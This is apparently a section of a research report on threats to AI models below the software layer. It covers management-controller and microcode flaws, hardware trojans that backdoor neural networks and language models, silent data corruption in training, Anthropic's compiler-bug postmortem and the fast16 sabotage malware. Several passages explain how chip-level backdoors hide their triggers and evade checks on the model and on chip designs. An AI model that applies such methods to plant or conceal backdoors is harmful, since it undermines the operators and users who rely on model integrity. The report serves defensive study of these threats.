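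A lasting fix needs new hardware, such as memory that counts how often a program activates each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Stronger error correction would also help, but it would take up more memory and slow the card further. Nvidia could also make existing cards safer by changing the driver. *GPUBreach* proposes keeping the GPU's memory tables physically apart from users' data, so that hammering could not easily reach them, and having the driver check whatever the GPU sends to the host before acting on it.

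## Firmware, management controllers and the chip itself

A server runs several pieces of firmware before it loads its operating system. This firmware controls what starts next, and software that loads later has few ways to check it. Manufacturers therefore try to ensure that a machine runs only firmware they have approved.

### How a server starts

When a server starts, its main processor first runs the system firmware, which prepares the memory and other devices. Many people still call this the BIOS, although most servers now follow a newer standard called UEFI. The system firmware loads a bootloader, a short program that finds the operating system, and the rest follows in order:

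root of trust → system firmware → bootloader → operating-system kernel → drivers

Each stage checks the next one before running it. The manufacturer computes a hash H(F) of the firmware file F and signs the hash with a private key, which produces a signature σ. The stage that does the checking holds the matching public key k. It runs F only if

Verify(k, H(F), σ) = true

Changing a firmware image changes its hash, and an attacker without the private key cannot sign the new hash. The root of trust comes first, so nothing earlier can check it. The manufacturer therefore builds it into a chip, usually as a small amount of code and a key that nobody can alter later. In UEFI, the checks between the system firmware and the operating-system kernel are called Secure Boot. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs make a similar check before they start their own firmware.

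Firmware signing fails if the private key leaks, if someone can make a different file that matches an existing signature, if the checking code has a bug, or if someone can switch the check off. Researchers have found a weak hash in AMD's processors, faulty checking code in Supermicro's servers and a way to disable Secure Boot through a management controller. Even a check that works correctly accepts an old version with known security holes, because its signature is still valid. A machine therefore needs a separate rule for refusing outdated versions.

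### What survives a new operating system

Administrators often deal with a compromised server by erasing its disks and reinstalling the operating system, but this replaces only some of the code the machine runs.

| Layer | What it controls | Location | Does a reinstall replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System firmware | Start-up of the processor and memory; choice of what loads next | Flash memory on the motherboard | No |
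| Management controller | Power, remote screen and keyboard, start-up disk, firmware updates | Its own flash memory | No |
| Processor microcode | How the main processor carries out some instructions | Built into the chip, with updates loaded at each start | Only updates that come with the operating system |
| GPU firmware | Start-up and management of the GPU | Partly in the driver package, partly on the card | Only the part in the driver package |

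The management controller gives an intruder the most access because it is a complete second computer. *Lights Out*, an August 2026 talk by HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, described how the controller starts before the server and keeps running after the server shuts down, until someone cuts the power. On some HPE and Dell models, it can also read the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover the NotPetya malware's keys from a locked machine.

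Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks does not remove an implant from the management controller, because the implant is in the controller's own memory. Updating the controller's firmware may not remove it either, because the controller carries out the update itself and reports which version it is running. iLOBleed, an implant that the security company Amnpardaz found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked the update and stayed in place. According to Moore, it had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. An owner who suspects such an implant has to rewrite the controller's memory without relying on the controller, or replace the board.

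### Weaknesses in management controllers

An attacker first has to get into the controller. MegaRAC, made by AMI, is a widely used controller firmware package. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it that let a remote attacker bypass the login. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists possible consequences including control of the server, altered firmware and physical damage from changed voltages. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. Millions of other machines, including Nvidia machines, also use AMI's controller firmware, but not all of them necessarily had the flaw.

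On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, citing evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025). It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The notice is good evidence that people break into these controllers, but it does not identify the attackers or describe what they did, so it gives no evidence about their interest in AI models. AMI had issued a patch in March, but owners depended on their server's manufacturer to pass it on.

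Two Nvidia security researchers, Tereshkin and Zabrocki, studied a common firmware package for baseboard management controllers without access to its source code, and presented the work at the DEF CON conference in 2023. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for nine of them, including one that gave them control of the controller before they had logged in. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how they then reached the server's operating system without a password for it, and how they disabled Secure Boot by changing the stored start-up settings. They tested this last step on a real machine. Secure Boot therefore offers limited protection on a server whose controller can change those settings.

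The firmware also lacked the standard protections against memory errors that most operating systems have had for years, and this made the attacks easier to write. AMI, which supplied the package, has since patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. The review matters for AI because Nvidia's DGX H100, a server built for training and running large models, also relies on a management controller.

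To keep access, an intruder needs the controller to accept altered firmware, which the controller's signature check should prevent. Supermicro's check has failed repeatedly. In 2025 the security company Binarly found that the patch for an earlier flaw was incomplete and that a new flaw defeated the root of trust. In both cases the controller accepted altered firmware as correctly signed. *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*, from heise online, reported that updates were available and that Supermicro knew of no attacks.

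The patch for the new flaw was also incomplete. Binarly told Supermicro in October 2025, and the two companies published the problem in January 2026. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that a real device started with an altered operating-system kernel in its controller and also accepted an older firmware version. An attacker would need administrator access to the controller, or would have to trick an administrator into installing the file. That is an obstacle, but the MegaRAC flaw shows that attackers sometimes get past the login. The attack did not require forging Supermicro's signature, and an owner who relied on the controller's own check would have seen a valid signature.

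Moore's 2026 research suggests that many controllers are still easy to reach. His scan of the public internet got answers from 126,151 addresses. He classed 83,659 of them as management controllers and 27,796 as decoys, which security teams set up to attract attackers. Among the 40,634 addresses that answered in IPMI, the standard protocol for remote management, he measured three weaknesses that researchers had described in 2013:

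| Weakness | Share of the 40,634 |
|---|---|
| Gives strangers a scrambled password that they can try to guess offline | 59.4% |
| Accepts a login without a user name | 18.7% |
| Completes a session without a password | 1.7% |

The first problem is part of the protocol's specification, so any controller that follows the specification has it. An owner can correct the second and third by changing a setting. A 2013 census found about 100,000 exposed controllers, so the number has fallen only modestly in 13 years. Another group, Lava, counted 36,872 exposed interfaces in July 2026, some of them in equipment for AI data centres (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). The counts probably differ because the teams searched in different ways.

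Moore also looked for new flaws, using language models for much of the analysis. He examined 282 firmware versions from 40 suppliers, which resulted in 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products that include controllers from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI, and the open-source OpenBMC. runZero is withholding the technical details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends, so a server with every available update may still have some of them.

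Keeping management controllers off the internet makes them harder to attack but does not remove the danger. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that a large GPU cluster may have thousands of servers on shared management networks, which could let an intruder move from one controller to others. Owners can reduce the risk by isolating these networks, removing default passwords, installing firmware updates and watching for unexpected changes to firmware or settings.

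### Forged instructions for AMD processors

Microcode is a layer inside the main processor that determines how the processor carries out some of its instructions. Manufacturers use microcode updates to fix faults in chips they have already sold. The processor is supposed to accept an update only if the manufacturer has signed it.

In September 2024 a team at Google told AMD that the signature check on its processors' microcode relied on an insecure hash function. The signature covers only the file's hash, so someone who can construct another file with the same hash can reuse the old signature. The team wrote their own microcode and showed that four generations of AMD's Zen processors accepted it.

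For a harmless demonstration, they used microcode to make the RDRAND instruction, which should return a random number, always return 4. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's explanation that the altered instruction also marked each number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. The experiment showed that someone other than the manufacturer can change what a processor's instructions do. It did not alter the arithmetic of a neural network, most of which large models perform on GPUs.

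AMD stressed that an attacker would need local administrator privileges and would have to develop the malicious microcode, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. This is a fair point for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already change almost any software. It is much less reassuring for confidential computing, which is meant to protect customers from the server's administrator. Google's team warned that forged microcode could defeat this protection.

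AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, and Google published the flaw on 3 February 2025, after a motherboard maker accidentally revealed that a patch existed. The list of affected processors later grew to include Zen 5. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from April, says that a complete repair requires new system firmware from the server's manufacturer and that an operating-system update alone is not enough. Confidential-computing customers can check for the fix through attestation. Others have to check the firmware version themselves or ask whoever runs the server.

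### From control of a server to control of a model

Firmware access would permit much more than anyone has demonstrated on a model.

| Access | What it would permit | What researchers or attackers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a management controller | Replacing the server's operating system, drivers or model files | Entered the operating system, disabled Secure Boot, wiped disks |
| Altered controller firmware | Keeping that control after a reinstall | Started a Supermicro device with altered firmware; kept iLOBleed in place through updates |
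| Forged microcode | Changing how the main processor carries out instructions | Made one instruction return a fixed number |

None of the results in the last column involved changing a model's answers. The malware fast16 did sabotage calculations, but it was ordinary software, not firmware. The concern about GPU firmware rests on inferences about Nvidia's design.

An intruder would most plausibly get from firmware to a model indirectly, by using a management controller to gain control of the operating system and then tampering with a driver, library or compiled model there. Changing particular answers from the controller itself would be awkward, because it handles power and start-up and doesn't process prompts or weights. The compromised firmware could also restore the tampering after each reinstall.

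A defender can look for altered files by reading the server's disk on a different, trusted machine and comparing the files' hashes with the published ones. Running the same model on a server with separate firmware would also help. If the same unexplained change reappeared after a clean reinstall, that would be a strong reason to suspect the layers beneath the reinstalled software.

### Trojans in the circuits

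A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the idea of using one to attack a neural network. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, put one into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran the altered design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

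The attack targeted a model that recognises traffic signs. The altered accelerator replaced 30 of the model's weights, or 0.069%, with the attacker's values during computation, while the model file outside the chip stayed the same. When a stop sign carried the trigger, the system classified it as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on that accelerator. The change enlarged the circuit by less than 1% and did not slow the model.

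Neither a hash of the model file nor an accuracy test would reveal this trojan. Imaging the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope might, but this requires expensive equipment and considerable skill, and the investigator would still have to recognise the malicious part in an unfamiliar design. Warnecke and colleagues say that such efforts are not feasible in practice.

They do acknowledge an easier test, which is to run the same model in software and compare many of its outputs with the accelerator's. This could reveal that something is wrong but would not identify the trigger. The test may work better than they suggest, because the accelerator used the attacker's weights whenever it ran the target model, even without the trigger. An exact comparison of scores might therefore reveal small differences on ordinary images. The chip also calculated with 8-bit fixed-point numbers, for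 which the order of addition matters far less than in floating-point arithmetic, so fewer harmless differences would confuse the tester.

The attack is difficult because the attacker needs access to the chip's design before manufacture and later to a device that contains both the chip and the model. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational companies could do this.

A later attack, *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), divides the backdoor between the model and the chip. When the trigger is present, the altered model still gives correct answers on a trusted chip, and only the altered chip turns them into wrong ones. On three standard sets of images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, the attack always succeeded, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images. Checks on the model alone found nothing because the backdoor works only with the altered chip.

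*HAMLOCK* also describes the trojan as undetectable in hardware, since it added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. The claim of undetectability is a prediction, because the team considered tests of the physical chip impractical and ran none. They studied only custom accelerators for small devices such as sensors and vehicles, and excluded commercial GPUs.

In November 2026 the same group extended the approach to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria et al., 2026), which tested three models on three tasks. The backdoor's highest success rate was 99.5% when the trigger was in the prompt and 99.9% when the model generated the trigger itself. A filter that inspects only prompts would miss a trigger the model generates. The attack also evaded representative checks of the model and automated inspection of the chip's design files,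 but the team again left out tests of the physical chip.

In both studies, the supplier handles the customer's model as well as the chip, and has to change some of the model's weights. A customer who supplied a clean model could in principle detect this by comparing the delivered weights with their own. The studies assume that the customer cannot read the weights back from the finished device, which is often realistic for a sealed product. A contract guaranteeing this access would reduce the attacker's advantage, but would not help a customer whose original download already contained the changes.

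These experiments make a malicious accelerator a credible threat, especially a custom one whose supplier also prepares the model. They do not measure how feasible a trojan would be in a data-centre GPU, whose designer usually does not know which models customers will run. *HAMLOCK* notes that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind in AI accelerators.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

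On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip the company sells in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, referred to "vulnerabilities and backdoors". The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

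Nvidia replied in August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that "there are no back doors in NVIDIA chips." The company argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia distinguished built-in controls from optional software that the owner can see and switch off.

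Within two weeks of the denial, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). But in January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy a different and more powerful chip, the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

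Meanwhile, the American proposals the regulator had mentioned moved forward. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, possibly by having each chip answer a signal. Beijing denounced the bill and two related measures in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, Congress was still negotiating the Act's inclusion in the annual defence bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

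Supporters of the bill reject the comparison with a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch. It also says location checks could run in software that the chip's owner can see and control. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him the tracking was feasible, although its industry association had called it potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

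Foster's account, if accurate, means that Nvidia could add tracking, not that the H20 already had it. The Chinese statement relied on American proposals and experts' remarks, not technical findings. Tracking or remote shutdown also would not by itself change a model's answers. China's underlying worry is still reasonable, because customers cannot read Nvidia's firmware and so cannot directly confirm the company's denial. An independent audit of the kind Wheeler suggests for closed software could cover the firmware, but customers would still have to take the circuits largely on trust.

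## What accidental faults do to training and inference

Chips and compilers also give wrong results when nobody has tampered with them. These accidents show how a wrong number spreads through a real training run or a commercial service and how long it can take people to notice.

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, so the program continues with the wrong number. The cause is often a tiny defect that factory tests missed, or one that developed as the chip aged. Error-correcting memory protects stored data but cannot detect a multiplication that gave the wrong product.

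Large training runs encounter these faults regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. These made up 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both companies' figures can only include faults that somebody noticed.

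*SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, found that errors depend heavily on the data. A GPU can pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training inputs. Such a defect resembles a backdoor in that testers are unlikely to hit its trigger, although nobody chose that trigger.

### How one wrong number spreads

At each training step, the model makes predictions in a forward pass through its layers. A backward pass then computes the gradient g, which an optimiser uses to adjust the weights W. An error in either pass can change the inputs to later operations and so change g.

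The simplest update, W ← W − ηg, uses each gradient only once. Language models usually need a more elaborate optimiser that also keeps a memory of earlier gradients. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, analyse a common one, AdamW. With their settings, and leaving out a few small terms, each step is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

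v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

W ← W − ηm/√v

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Suppose a weight's gradient is normally 1, so that m and v are also 1, and a fault makes it 101 for one step. Then m jumps to 11 and v to about 11.2, and the weight moves about 3.3 times as far as it should. The error in m fades within about 50 steps, but v takes around 700 steps to lose half its error. In the meantime, the weight moves at about a third of its normal speed.

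Even after both averages recover, W differs from what it would have been, so a single error affects every later step.

A common safeguard is clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its total size exceeds a limit. Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping prevented the worst damage in their tests. Without it, one corrupted gradient could make v infinite, after which the affected weights stopped changing. But if the gradient's total size is infinite, clipping multiplies every finite value in the gradient by zero. That batch of data then contributes nothing, and the optimiser updates the weights using only what it stored from earlier gradients.

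Large training runs divide each batch among many GPUs and average their gradients. If one of N GPUs makes an error e in its gradient, the average is wrong by e/N. Averaging shrinks the error, but an enormous error will still be large. Every GPU then applies the same wrong update, so comparing their copies of the model would not reveal the error.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Most research on silent corruption simulates the faults. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 real servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some were healthy at first and began to fail only after customers had used them for training.

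The team paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. They used the XLA compiler to fix the order of every operation, and confirmed that all their healthy servers produced identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from a hardware fault rather than ordinary rounding.

They first compared the results of individual parts of each layer, using a 16-layer model with a design similar to Llama 3 8B. After each comparison, they replaced the faulty server's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. In a separate experiment with 32 layers, they let errors spread through one whole training step, measured the gradient, and then restored the correct weights. They expressed the gradient error as

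‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g′ is the faulty server's gradient, g is the correct one, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers. A selection of the servers shows how much the faults varied:

| Server | Wrong values in forward attention results | Largest gradient error in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |
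| 13 | None | 0.4% |
| 3 | None | Less than a trillionth of 1% |

In the worst case, on server 9, individual wrong values differed from the correct ones by an average of nearly ten trillion times the correct value, but the server's gradient was never wrong by more than 1.7%. Relative error can exaggerate the damage because even a small error can be many times larger than a correct value close to zero.

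The frequency of errors did not reliably predict their effect on the gradient, partly because measuring the errors changed how often they occurred. Pausing to compare every part of a layer reduced the load on the chips, and the lighter load seems to have caused fewer errors. Server 14 rarely failed during these comparisons, but its gradient was wrong at every step when the team compared results only once per step. Errors may therefore be more frequent in normal operation than the table shows.

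For the longer test, the team stopped correcting the faulty servers and let the errors accumulate. The training loss was nearly identical on all the servers, but the weights on the faulty servers moved steadily away from those on the healthy ones. Server 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift as well.

The weights drifted at a similar rate on most of the servers, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault only starts the drift. Once the weights differ slightly, ordinary training carries the two models further apart.

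A model can drift without getting worse. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they repeated the training on a healthy server with the examples in a different order. Reordering alone changed 6.7% of the answers on one reading test and 57% on a mathematics test. Models trained on the faulty servers generally differed from the healthy one by no more than this, and most were about as accurate.

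The exception was server 6, whose model scored zero on the reading test. The model's loss had jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover. On other servers the loss jumped earlier and the models ended up fine. Server 6 also trained normal models for the mathematics test and for another set of questions, so a few successful jobs do not show that a machine is sound.

A developer who watched only the loss would have noticed the severe fault on server 6 but missed most of the others. Server 10, for example, corrupted calculations throughout the experiments without visibly affecting the loss. Altenbernd's team also added checksums to the matrix multiplications, but these did not detect the faults reliably. The team suspects that the faults were in other parts of the chips.

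The study covered only 15 servers, each training a model by itself, and all of them had already failed a test. Faults that no test detects may behave differently. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a later study of real faulty hardware, found that the impact depends strongly on how stable the training is, and that training larger models could produce NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer uses for an invalid result.

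### Thousands of simulated faults

Simulation is somewhat less realistic but allows many more experiments. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied permanent defects, which can corrupt calculations repeatedly for as long as a GPU is in use. They simulated these defects in the design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of error. They then trained two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, while reproducing the error patterns that the chip's own checks would miss.

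The team completed 7,664 training runs, each on 16 GPUs with one simulated defect. They judged the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Since perplexity varied by up to 1% between fault-free runs, they counted only larger differences as changes. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit half precision | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
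| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The 8-bit format crashed most often, so it looks worst for reliability, but it looks best for integrity because a crash prompts an investigation and very few of the finished runs were damaged. In half precision, more runs finished with a damaged model. When the defect was active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, but one run in twenty ended above 192.

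In some runs the loss spiked and then recovered, while in others it spiked so often that it never recovered. Two other kinds of damage were harder to see. In what Tyagi and colleagues call silent degradation, the loss settled at a higher level without spikes or invalid numbers. In gradual drift, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run, as they had on the real servers.

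A developer could easily miss silent degradation. The researchers recognised it because they had a fault-free run to compare against. A company training its largest model usually has only one run and cannot know exactly what the loss should have been.

Most training software skips a step if the loss becomes NaN or infinite. This check kept many runs from crashing, but it cannot detect a wrong number that looks valid. Some half-precision runs finished with perplexity up to 600% above normal.

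The team also gave some of the larger models two language tests. Models that had recovered or drifted scored lower than fault-free ones, even though their perplexity was close to normal. This suggests lasting harm that perplexity does not reveal. It also seems at odds with the fine-tuning results from the real servers, where most faults had no more effect than changing the order of the examples. The difference may come from the type of training, the tests or the faults themselves.

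Altenbernd and colleagues studied intermittent faults in Llama-style models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They chose faults with a strong effect and made them far more frequent than in a real data centre. A fault began about every 100 steps and lasted for up to five. After 10,000 steps, the models were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind fault-free models, so each fault had set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

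The team's detector looks for sudden jumps in how far the weights move, with gradient size as a supporting signal, and repeats the step when it finds one. This returned the loss at all three sizes to its fault-free level and slowed training by about 1%. The test was somewhat generous, because the researchers switched the fault off during each repeat. The detector is also designed to ignore small errors, which the team regard as harmless noise.

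*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) gave reasons to doubt that small errors are always harmless. It compared a fault's largest effect on the loss with the effect that remained at the end of training. Some faults caused a large jump in the loss that later training mostly repaired, while others barely moved it at the time but did the most lasting damage. An alarm that reacts to large jumps would miss the second kind.

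They then tested several forms of protection on models with the designs of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from scratch. Each test lasted 814 steps and included 813 faults. A fault corrupted either 10 values or 100,000. For the Llama model, perplexity rose by the following amounts:

| Protection | 10 values per fault | 100,000 values per fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | Training failed |
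| Watch for jumps in the loss | 4.03 | 27.6 |
| Watch for NaN and infinite values | 4.04 | 28.6 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' method | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | About 0 | 0.17 |

The two simplest checks were almost useless against the smaller faults. The method from Altenbernd's team did better, but small faults still caused more damage than large ones, presumably because it detected the large ones more often. The method also slowed training by 12%, compared with about 1% in the original tests, so the slowdown depends heavily on how and where it runs.

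Without protection, the smaller faults changed the Llama model's weights by 0.69% of their overall size. The faulty and fault-free models still agreed on the most likely next token 94% of the time. A developer who saw only the finished model would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

TrainSDC repeats some calculations, monitors the size of others and rescales the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. It slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model. The rescaling limits the damage from faults without detecting them, and was the most effective single part against small faults. In a separate test, the monitor alone detected only 35% of the small faults and 85% of the large ones on the Llama model, and 15% and 67% on the Qwen model. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

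These results are promising, but Xia and colleagues tested their method on the kind of fault they had designed it for. The models were also small and early in training. Neither they nor Altenbernd's team tested permanent defects, which might produce the same error when the software repeats a calculation.

### The compiler bug at Anthropic

A wrong result during inference does not change the weights, but it can still affect many users. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which explains why some answers from Claude got worse in August and early September 2025.

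Two of the three issues were separate from the compiler bug. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the model's requests. The other was a configuration error on Google's TPU chips that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third issue was a latent bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs. To write the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate token. The software then discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. Sorting all the candidates takes time because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate routine to find the most likely ones. The routine could make mistakes among very unlikely tokens, where they would hardly matter. But the bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which could leave out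 the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token. Engineers traced this to a mismatch in precision: the model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler had moved some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two parts of the program could then calculate different tokens as the most likely, and the top token could be left off the list. The engineers added a workaround.

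In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had also been hiding the older bug in the approximate routine, so removing it exposed that bug. This would have been hard to predict from reviewing only the new code, because the faulty routine was in the compiler, the layer below.

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic explains that when engineers reduced the problem to a short test program, the program gave the correct result on an ordinary processor. So a test on different hardware would have missed the bug.

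Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, dates the problem from 26 August to 5 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and some requests to Sonnet 4. Those dates span about ten days, while InfoQ reported "almost two weeks". Anthropic later found that user complaints about Opus 3 were also consistent with the bug, and withdrew the new code from that model on 12 September, 17 days after the problem began. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. The postmortem gives no estimate of how many answers the compiler bug affected.

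Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, missed the decline. This was partly because Claude can usually still reach the right answer after the software picks one poor word, so the score on a benchmark that marks only the final answer may barely change. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to distinguish from chance.

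User complaints were an important clue, but they were confusing because three faults were active at once and affected platforms differently. Privacy rules protected users by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this also slowed the search for examples of the problem.

Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, accepting a slight loss of speed. It also worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. To catch similar problems sooner, it developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software and decided to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. These continuous checks are especially useful for catching faults that depend on the real batch size or hardware.

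InfoQ quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. He has a point, because comparing the approximate routine with an exact one could have revealed a missing top token much more directly than a benchmark. But the test would have had to reproduce the conditions that triggered the bug, which came and went depending on the surrounding operations.

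### Differences from deliberate tampering

These accidents are fairly good evidence that sabotage could work if it only aimed to make a model worse. Random faults harmed models without crashing them, and a compiler bug lowered the quality of a major commercial service for more than a week.

These studies of accidental faults are much weaker evidence about backdoors. A backdoor needs a specific change that makes the model respond to a trigger, but a random fault pushes the weights in no particular direction. None of the studies looked for a backdoor in the damaged models. The experiments with altered training libraries are more relevant because they were designed to create hidden behaviour and measured how well it worked.

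A deliberate error could also be rarer than a random one, or better hidden. Researchers tested the detectors on random bit flips, so the reported success rates do not measure how often the detectors would catch a deliberate change. In TrainSDC's tests, even random faults were harder to detect when they affected fewer values.

On the other hand, a saboteur could fail even where accidental faults cause damage, because an attacker may need a particular result at a particular time, not just any damage. Training absorbed most rare faults in the simulations, and it might gradually undo a deliberate change too. The XLA bug was hard to find because it depended on so many irrelevant details, but the same unpredictability would have made it a poor tool for controlling Claude's answers.

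A defective GPU is usually one among thousands of working ones, so repeating its work on another GPU can expose the fault. Repeating the work on another machine won't expose a tampered library if every machine in the cluster has the same one.

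## Recorded sabotage of calculations and compromised software

The malware fast16, written in 2005, could make every computer in a facility give the same wrong answer. It altered engineering simulations rather than neural networks, but it is the closest known precedent for tampering below a model because it left the simulation software's files unchanged. Most other recorded attacks on compilers, build systems and AI packages aimed to steal information or give attackers access to computers.

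### How fast16 changed results

The security company SentinelOne published *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis of the malware of that name, in April and updated it in May. One part of fast16 copied it to other Windows computers on the same network. Another part, a driver in the operating-system kernel, altered the instructions of certain programs in memory when the computer loaded them from disk. Anyone who compared the program files with the originals on a clean machine would have found no difference.

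Most of the driver's changes redirected the program to other code, but one added block used floating-point arithmetic to rescale three lists of numbers. Malware that steals data or opens a way into a network doesn't need such arithmetic, so SentinelOne concluded that the purpose was to corrupt results.

An engineer could have exposed fast16 by repeating a calculation on a clean computer. But a second machine in the same facility would probably have given the same wrong answer, because the malware had copied itself there too. It also avoided computers that had any of 18 security products installed.

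SentinelOne searched for the target by turning the driver's rules for recognising code into search patterns and running them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and all did precise calculations in fields such as civil engineering and physics. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, a Chinese program for structural analysis, and MOHID, which models water. SentinelOne could not tell what the three lists of numbers represented.

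In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program. The driver made the program report too low a pressure, but only in simulations of high explosives, and only under conditions that Symantec associates with the uranium core of a nuclear weapon. An engineer who used an infected copy of LS-DYNA to simulate a car crash would have got correct results. Fast16 therefore worked like a backdoor triggered by a particular kind of simulation, and ordinary test cases would not have found it.

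This precision was possible because the driver altered the simulation program itself, which tracks the materials and explosives being simulated. Fast16 is therefore better evidence that a malicious model compiler is dangerous than that an attacker could carry out precise sabotage through a library like cuBLAS, which has much less information about the computation it is part of.

The driver contained separate rules for nine or ten builds of the two programs. An update to either program could have stopped the tampering until the attackers adapted. Anyone who tried something similar against an AI system would have the same difficulty, since its compilers and libraries change several times a year.

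### Who wrote it, and against whom?

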